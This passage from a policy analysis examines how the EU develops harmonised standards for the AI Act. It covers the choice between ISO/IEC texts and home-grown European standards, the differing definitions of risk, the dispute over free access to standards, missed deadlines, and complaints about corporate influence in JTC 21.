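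Three of the five high risks of international standards are about money: travel, funding schemes and the budgets of national bodies. More funding would address these without Europe writing any extra standards. In November 2024 the Forum made recommendations on funding international work, which CEN-CENELEC includes in its list of the Forum's outputs. The Commission's formal demands, such as separating the clauses that support EU law from the rest, are a high risk for both European and international standards, so they favour neither.

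That leaves European values as the main argument against international texts. The workstream reasoned that ISO and IEC include societal groups differently, which might lead to standards that reflect European values less well. It did not base this concern on a comparison of clauses.

For AI, that difference is probably smaller than the ratings suggest. ETUC told its readers that non-profit organisations can apply for a liaison role in SC 42, which lets them see drafts and contribute. The European process also has problems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting in Europe, which led to the November 2026 request for more openness.

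The medium rating for the Brussels effect counts against Breton's argument. He wanted European standards to become global benchmarks, but the members rated this below the influence that Europeans can have by working inside international committees. They also gave a high rating to the risk that other countries would not adopt a European standard, so that exporters would have to comply with two standards. The members may have underrated the Brussels effect, since it is hard to observe from within one industry, but the Commission had no figures to counter their judgement.

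Officials from the Commission's industry department offered a counterargument at the 2023 workshop. They doubted how far ISO and IEC standards open global markets, because regulators elsewhere can base their rules on other standards. American regulators, for instance, may choose standards from private bodies such as ASTM. That seems a fair point, and it weakens the benefit that exporters value most. But on critical raw materials, the Forum's members stressed alignment with international standards, and the officials said the Commission was following their advice.

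### From machinery to AI

The same basic trade-off applies to AI. A company that sells an AI system in several regions pays for extra testing and paperwork if the standards differ, and the Commission's consultants assess AI standards much as they do machinery standards. Experts are also in short supply for AI, and workshop participants said it was hard to recruit people who understand both AI and ethics.

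The costs would probably be smaller in AI, because software is easier to vary by region, whereas a different machinery standard can force a manufacturer to redesign a product or run a second production line. But the group chose machinery because Europe has long led that field technologically. It judged home-grown standards a poor fit where other countries are ahead. Although it rated that risk only medium, the risk would deserve more weight in AI.

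Machinery standards have also built up over more than 40 years. A standard can decouple only if the Official Journal cited an earlier version, so hardly any AI standards can. The question for AI is whether to start from an international text at all.

AI standards also differ from machinery standards because they involve fundamental rights. Machinery standards deal mainly with physical safety, and countries broadly agree that machines should not injure their operators. One workshop group argued that most countries also agree on fundamental rights but rank them differently when they conflict. If so, an ISO committee could agree on how to test a hiring system for bias but not on how much accuracy an employer should give up to reduce it. That would justify a European standard for the trade-off while leaving the test method to ISO.

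The Commission held a similar view at the time. An official from its digital department told the workshop that international work often covered the basis for most of the AI Act's requirements, but that many cases needed adjustments. His colleagues wanted alignment wherever possible, though not at the expense of EU values and fundamental rights. This qualified preference for international standards is much milder than Breton's language about control.

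### The dispute over free access

A separate dispute, over public access to standards, could push Europe towards home-grown standards for reasons unrelated to values. In March 2024, two non-profit groups won the *Public.Resource.Org* case against the Commission (C-588/21 P). Since then, anyone has been able to request harmonised standards under the EU's access-to-documents law. By March 2025 the Commission had received around 350 requests covering about 500 eligible standards, according to the Council of the EU presentation. People can read these standards on platforms run by the national standards bodies or on the Commission's own portal.

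Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers said the judgment would require "a full reset" of the European system. CEN and CENELEC emphasised that the standards remain under copyright, according to Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024). Both may be right, because copyright is worth less to a seller once customers can read the text for free.

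ISO and IEC have more to lose. When Europe adopts an ISO text and the Commission cites it, the text becomes part of a harmonised standard, and people can ask to see it. But ISO and its members sell the same text worldwide, so an EU decision to release it could cost them sales in countries where EU law does not apply. ISO and IEC might then refuse to let Europe adopt their texts for this purpose, or ask for compensation. IBF Solutions, which sells product-compliance software, has warned that free access could decouple European from international standards for this reason.

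ISO and IEC sued on 6 December 2024 (T-631/24) to annul a Commission decision granting access to their standards. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) sets out their case. They argue that the March judgment covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest justified releasing international ones. They also claim the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, failed to consult them and gave access to people anywhere in the world. The General Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

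Their first argument is weaker than it looks. If a harmonised standard reproduces an ISO text word for word, it is hard to see how the Commission could release one and withhold the other. The claim for compensation seems stronger, and a later judgment gives it some support.

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on EU tobacco law (C-155/24), which limits certain cigarette emissions and refers to ISO methods for measuring them. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, the Court held that people must have free access to those methods, and that the EU must bear the cost because its lawmakers made them compulsory. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the ruling does not settle the ISO and IEC case. But it makes it harder to argue for keeping international standards behind a paywall when EU law relies on them, and harder for the EU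 to expect those standards without paying for them.

The Commission reads the rulings broadly. The head of its standards policy unit told a March 2026 hearing that standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to the EESC. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would create dedicated repositories for free access, EUbusiness reported. Adach lists access problems, and their effect on the use of international standards, among the reasons for the reform. A repository would make standards easier to find but would not by itself settle what ISO and IEC are owed.

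Until that is settled, standards developed in Europe have a practical advantage. CEN and CENELEC hold the rights to them and already accept the current access arrangements, so the Commission can cite a JTC 21 text without a dispute with ISO or IEC. The standard on AI system logging, which ETUC expects to support part of the AI Act's record-keeping rules, could be harder for the Commission to cite even if it fits the law, because ISO and IEC lead its development.

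## The Commission's requests for AI standards and what came of them

The Commission began asking for AI standards before the Forum existed and two years before the AI Act became law. It issued a first draft request on 20 May 2022, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ETUC’s position on the draft standardization request*. The Commission wanted harmonised standards ready when the Act started to apply, which it expected around the turn of 2025. It issued a second draft in December 2022, made the formal request in May 2023 and replaced that request in June 2025.

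### How ETSI lost its place

The Commission originally planned to involve all three European standardisation organisations. By 5 December 2022 it had narrowed the request to CEN and CENELEC, as the French AI news site ActuIA reported.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) gave ETSI only a consulting role. The Commission acknowledged ETSI's expertise, notably in security, and told CEN and CENELEC to discuss a possible contribution with it. If the three could not agree, CEN and CENELEC only had to explain why. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, said in its *Standardisation Request AI* that it was "highly concerned" about ETSI's exclusion.

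The December draft contains no explanation for the change. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the EU reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the Strategy's complaint about ETSI voting. The Commission may instead have left ETSI out because JTC 21 already existed and could take on the work. But CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission still planned to include ETSI almost a year later.

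Voting probably isn't the whole explanation either. If votes had been the Commission's only worry, it could have waited for the December 2022 voting amendment to take effect. It may also have cared about who would draft the text, or it may have been in a hurry.

The same draft lists strengthening the EU's "digital sovereignty" among the policy aims that the drafters should take into account. It also requires CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" that threatens the Commission's policy objectives. Both passages are in line with Breton's views. The 2025 request omits them, and its stated aims follow Article 40(3) of the Act: investment, legal certainty, competitiveness, global cooperation and balanced participation.

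### The same ten areas under a new decision

The Commission adopted the formal request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023. According to iTeh Standards' *M/593*, its title refers to "Union policy on artificial intelligence", whereas the December draft referred to "safe and trustworthy" AI. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, so harmonised standards had no law to support yet. The Commission therefore asked for European standards on the Act's main topics and planned to amend the request later.

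The Commission had planned to amend its earlier request but instead repealed and replaced it. In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), also known as C(2025)3871, the Commission explains that the changes were too extensive for an amendment to be clear. JTC 21 carried on with the same projects, so the replacement interrupted little in practice, and CEN and CENELEC still call the new decision an amendment.

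The ten areas stayed the same throughout: risk management, data governance and quality, record-keeping through logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

The Commission's requests became more demanding in some areas, including accuracy. In December 2022 it asked for a standard that would let providers declare how accurate their systems are. By 2025 it wanted providers to select suitable accuracy measures, declare them, and "reliably measure and validate" the results, with the risks to people in mind. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had criticised the Act's reliance on accuracy metrics in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* (2023), because accuracy is often misleading and is only one measure of performance. Both versions of the request partly avoid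 this problem by defining accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for.

### A stricter test for ISO and IEC texts

In the December 2022 draft, the Commission allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO and IEC standards, provided they adapted them to EU law. It also said that international standards could help trade and build a shared view of trustworthy AI.

The 2025 request is more cautious about international standards. Under recital 16, harmonised standards may still be "based fully or partially" on ISO or IEC texts, but standards for the AI Act "should not be based on such international standards unless compatibility" with the Act's purpose and approach can be ensured. In particular, they have to be consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with EU values and principles.

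An ISO text that Europe has adapted well enough would pass both tests. The difference between them matters for a text built on another concept, which a committee would have to rework fundamentally. In 2022, the committee could adopt such a text and plan the corrections. After 2025, anyone proposing it has to show first that the corrections will work. This is a real shift towards European texts, although the test concerns a standard's content rather than its origin.

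Article 40(3) of the Act is friendlier in tone towards international standards, since it requires participants to take account of those consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests. A committee can satisfy both provisions by studying the ISO text, keeping what fits and writing the rest. Recital 16 is narrower in one respect, because its list omits "interests". The commercial interests of European firms would therefore be a poor reason to reject an ISO text under that recital, which makes the recital easier to defend under trade law than the Act's wording.

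Recitals explain a decision but do not create obligations by themselves. The binding requirements, in Annex II, are milder. CEN and CENELEC must take international work into account "to the extent appropriate", and terminology must build on international terms "as much as possible". The 2022 draft already had the terminology rule in a footnote, and in 2025 the Commission added that the terms must fit the Act.

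### Two meanings of risk

The Act and ISO define "risk" differently. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and in 2025 the Commission copied this definition into the request. ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are normally those of the organisation using the standard.

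A company might sell a system for ranking job applicants that wrongly screens out 8 percent of qualified applicants over 50 but only 4 percent of younger ones. If 10,000 qualified people over 50 apply in a year, the system wrongly screens out 800 of them, compared with 400 at the younger group's rate.

Under the Act, those lost chances are the harm. The provider has to estimate how likely and how serious they are, including whether they amount to age discrimination. It then has to reduce the risk through design as far as is technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it might retrain the system or require human review before the system rejects anyone.

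Under the ISO definition, the provider starts with its own objectives, such as revenue, reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The treatment of applicants matters only to the extent that it affects those objectives. If the provider expects the errors to cost €50,000 in complaints and lost customers, and retraining to cost €200,000, leaving the system alone could be sound risk management.

Under ISO's definition, the company could still make fair treatment an objective, and it would then have to look at the same rejection rates. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, also requires organisations to assess how an AI system may affect individuals and society. The remaining difference is that ISO largely lets the company decide how much weight to give those effects, while the Act makes protecting people a condition for selling the system. This difference is a much better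 argument for a European text than anything in the 2022 Strategy, because a reader can check it against the wording.

One expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a regulation. The expert said the definition would have let companies inappropriately balance profit against human rights.

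### Why JTC 21 did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 looked like an obvious candidate for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say the United States and large technology companies pushed strongly for it. JTC 21 instead wrote its own standard, EN 18286, which circulated in draft as prEN 18286.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, argued that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes while the AI Act deals with products. This is true of the Act in general but less so of Article 17, which is also about an organisation's processes. The important difference is that Article 17 requires procedures meant to keep a particular product within the law, including a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company can run a good general management system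 without either.

The European Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for meeting Article 17, finding "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management systems.

Those who prefer adoption reasonably reply that a multinational that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would have to maintain a second set of procedures for Europe, and that the extra paperwork might not make its products any safer. The Forum's members had rated a single standard for global sales as a major benefit for this reason. Europe could have adopted the ISO text and added the missing legal requirements through common modifications. Hallensleben acknowledged that global companies want European standards as close as possible to international ones.

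Common modifications would have worked well for adding a missing procedure but less well for changing the definition of risk, because so many other clauses depend on it. JTC 21 eventually settled on something in between. Its experts went through the material line by line, following the international text where they could and departing from it where the Act required. The compromise seems sensible, but it came late. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

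JTC 21 has adopted other international standards with less trouble, including ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 23053 on AI systems that use machine learning, and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. The first two give European drafters the common vocabulary the Commission asked for. Adopting the third did no harm to the Act because it is only guidance.

The central standards in JTC 21's programme are "homegrown", the word The European Files, a policy magazine, uses for the whole series. But on the progress dashboard that JTC 21 published in autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards in development had a high or very high similarity to ISO and IEC work. Most of the European drafting is where the legal requirements are most specific.

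### Missed deadlines

In the December 2022 draft request, the Commission wanted the standards in all ten areas finished by 31 January 2025. The final request moved the deadline to 30 April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

The Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards in February 2025. About a dozen officials took part, because the Commission had decided to rely on its own experts for AI instead of its usual outside consultants. They used the consultants' checklist and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. JTC 21 would have had to solve these problems in any text meant to give legal certainty across ten connected subjects, and none of them is mainly a dispute about ISO.

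The new deadline in the June 2025 request was hardly realistic. The Commission adopted the request on 23 June and asked for the finished standards by 31 August, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC had two months just to submit an updated work programme, and they had to report on their work every three months, although the standards were due before the first report. They missed the deadline. Even the quality management draft, the most advanced of the home-grown standards, had not yet gone out for public comment.

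In mid-October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A draft that won approval after public comment could go to publication without a separate final vote, and a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves months, but it also removes a chance for national bodies to object to the final wording, and consumer groups and small firms find it harder to follow a small drafting group. The boards therefore put speed ahead of the broad participation that the Commission gives as a reason to trust European standards.

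By February 2026 the Official Journal had still not cited any standard for the AI Act. The European Commission said it was "aware and concerned", but it was not planning to adopt common specifications. It preferred to consider guidance that could fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025 to simplify how the AI Act takes effect. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

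Of the standards developed in Europe for the request, only EN 18286, on quality management, appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Official Journal has cited it. Quality management is one of the ten areas the request covers. A provider of a hiring system now has a European standard for organising its compliance work, but still lacks finished ones on central questions such as how to test its training data for bias.

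The work is late by the Commission's deadlines but faster than usual. EN 18286 took just over three years from the 2023 request to adoption, while requested standards take nearly five years on average to be published. The Commission wanted standards for a new technology and an unfinished law in about two years, which would have been difficult whichever route JTC 21 chose. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 explains part of the delay, and the novelty of the work probably explains more.

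The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, so the remaining standards are due before December 2027. If JTC 21 needs longer, the Commission may have to extend or replace the request.

### The complaint about corporate influence

Standards drafted in Europe may not reflect European interests. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21 or were described by others as taking part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 percent. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16 percent and civil society for 9 percent. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones.

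One expert told the group that one reason to write standards in Europe was to have only Europeans in the room, but had attended meetings "where I have been the only European in the room, period". Another described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. These anecdotes are anonymous, but they match ECIPE's earlier warning that multinationals can work through several national bodies at once. The group's sources said large technology companies are even more dominant at ISO and IEC.

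The European Commission disputes the overall picture. It cites JTC 21's 2025 survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. The two counts are similar, but the first includes only people who advertise their role, and the survey includes only those who responded. A self-employed consultant might also count as industry in the first and as independent in the survey. Neither count shows who wrote the clauses, which matters more than who attended.

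The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It noted that a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers and do not draft standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that it did not hold information on affiliations. It also argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts and minutes, since a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. This reading of the case is coherent, but it gives the public a right to see the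 rules only after the important choices have been made.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also cover agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

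The European Ombudsman's decision, announced on 27 November 2026, mostly favoured the Commission. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. But she also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

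The Commission may soon have stronger means. Its October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would add transparency and inclusivity requirements, according to Adach.
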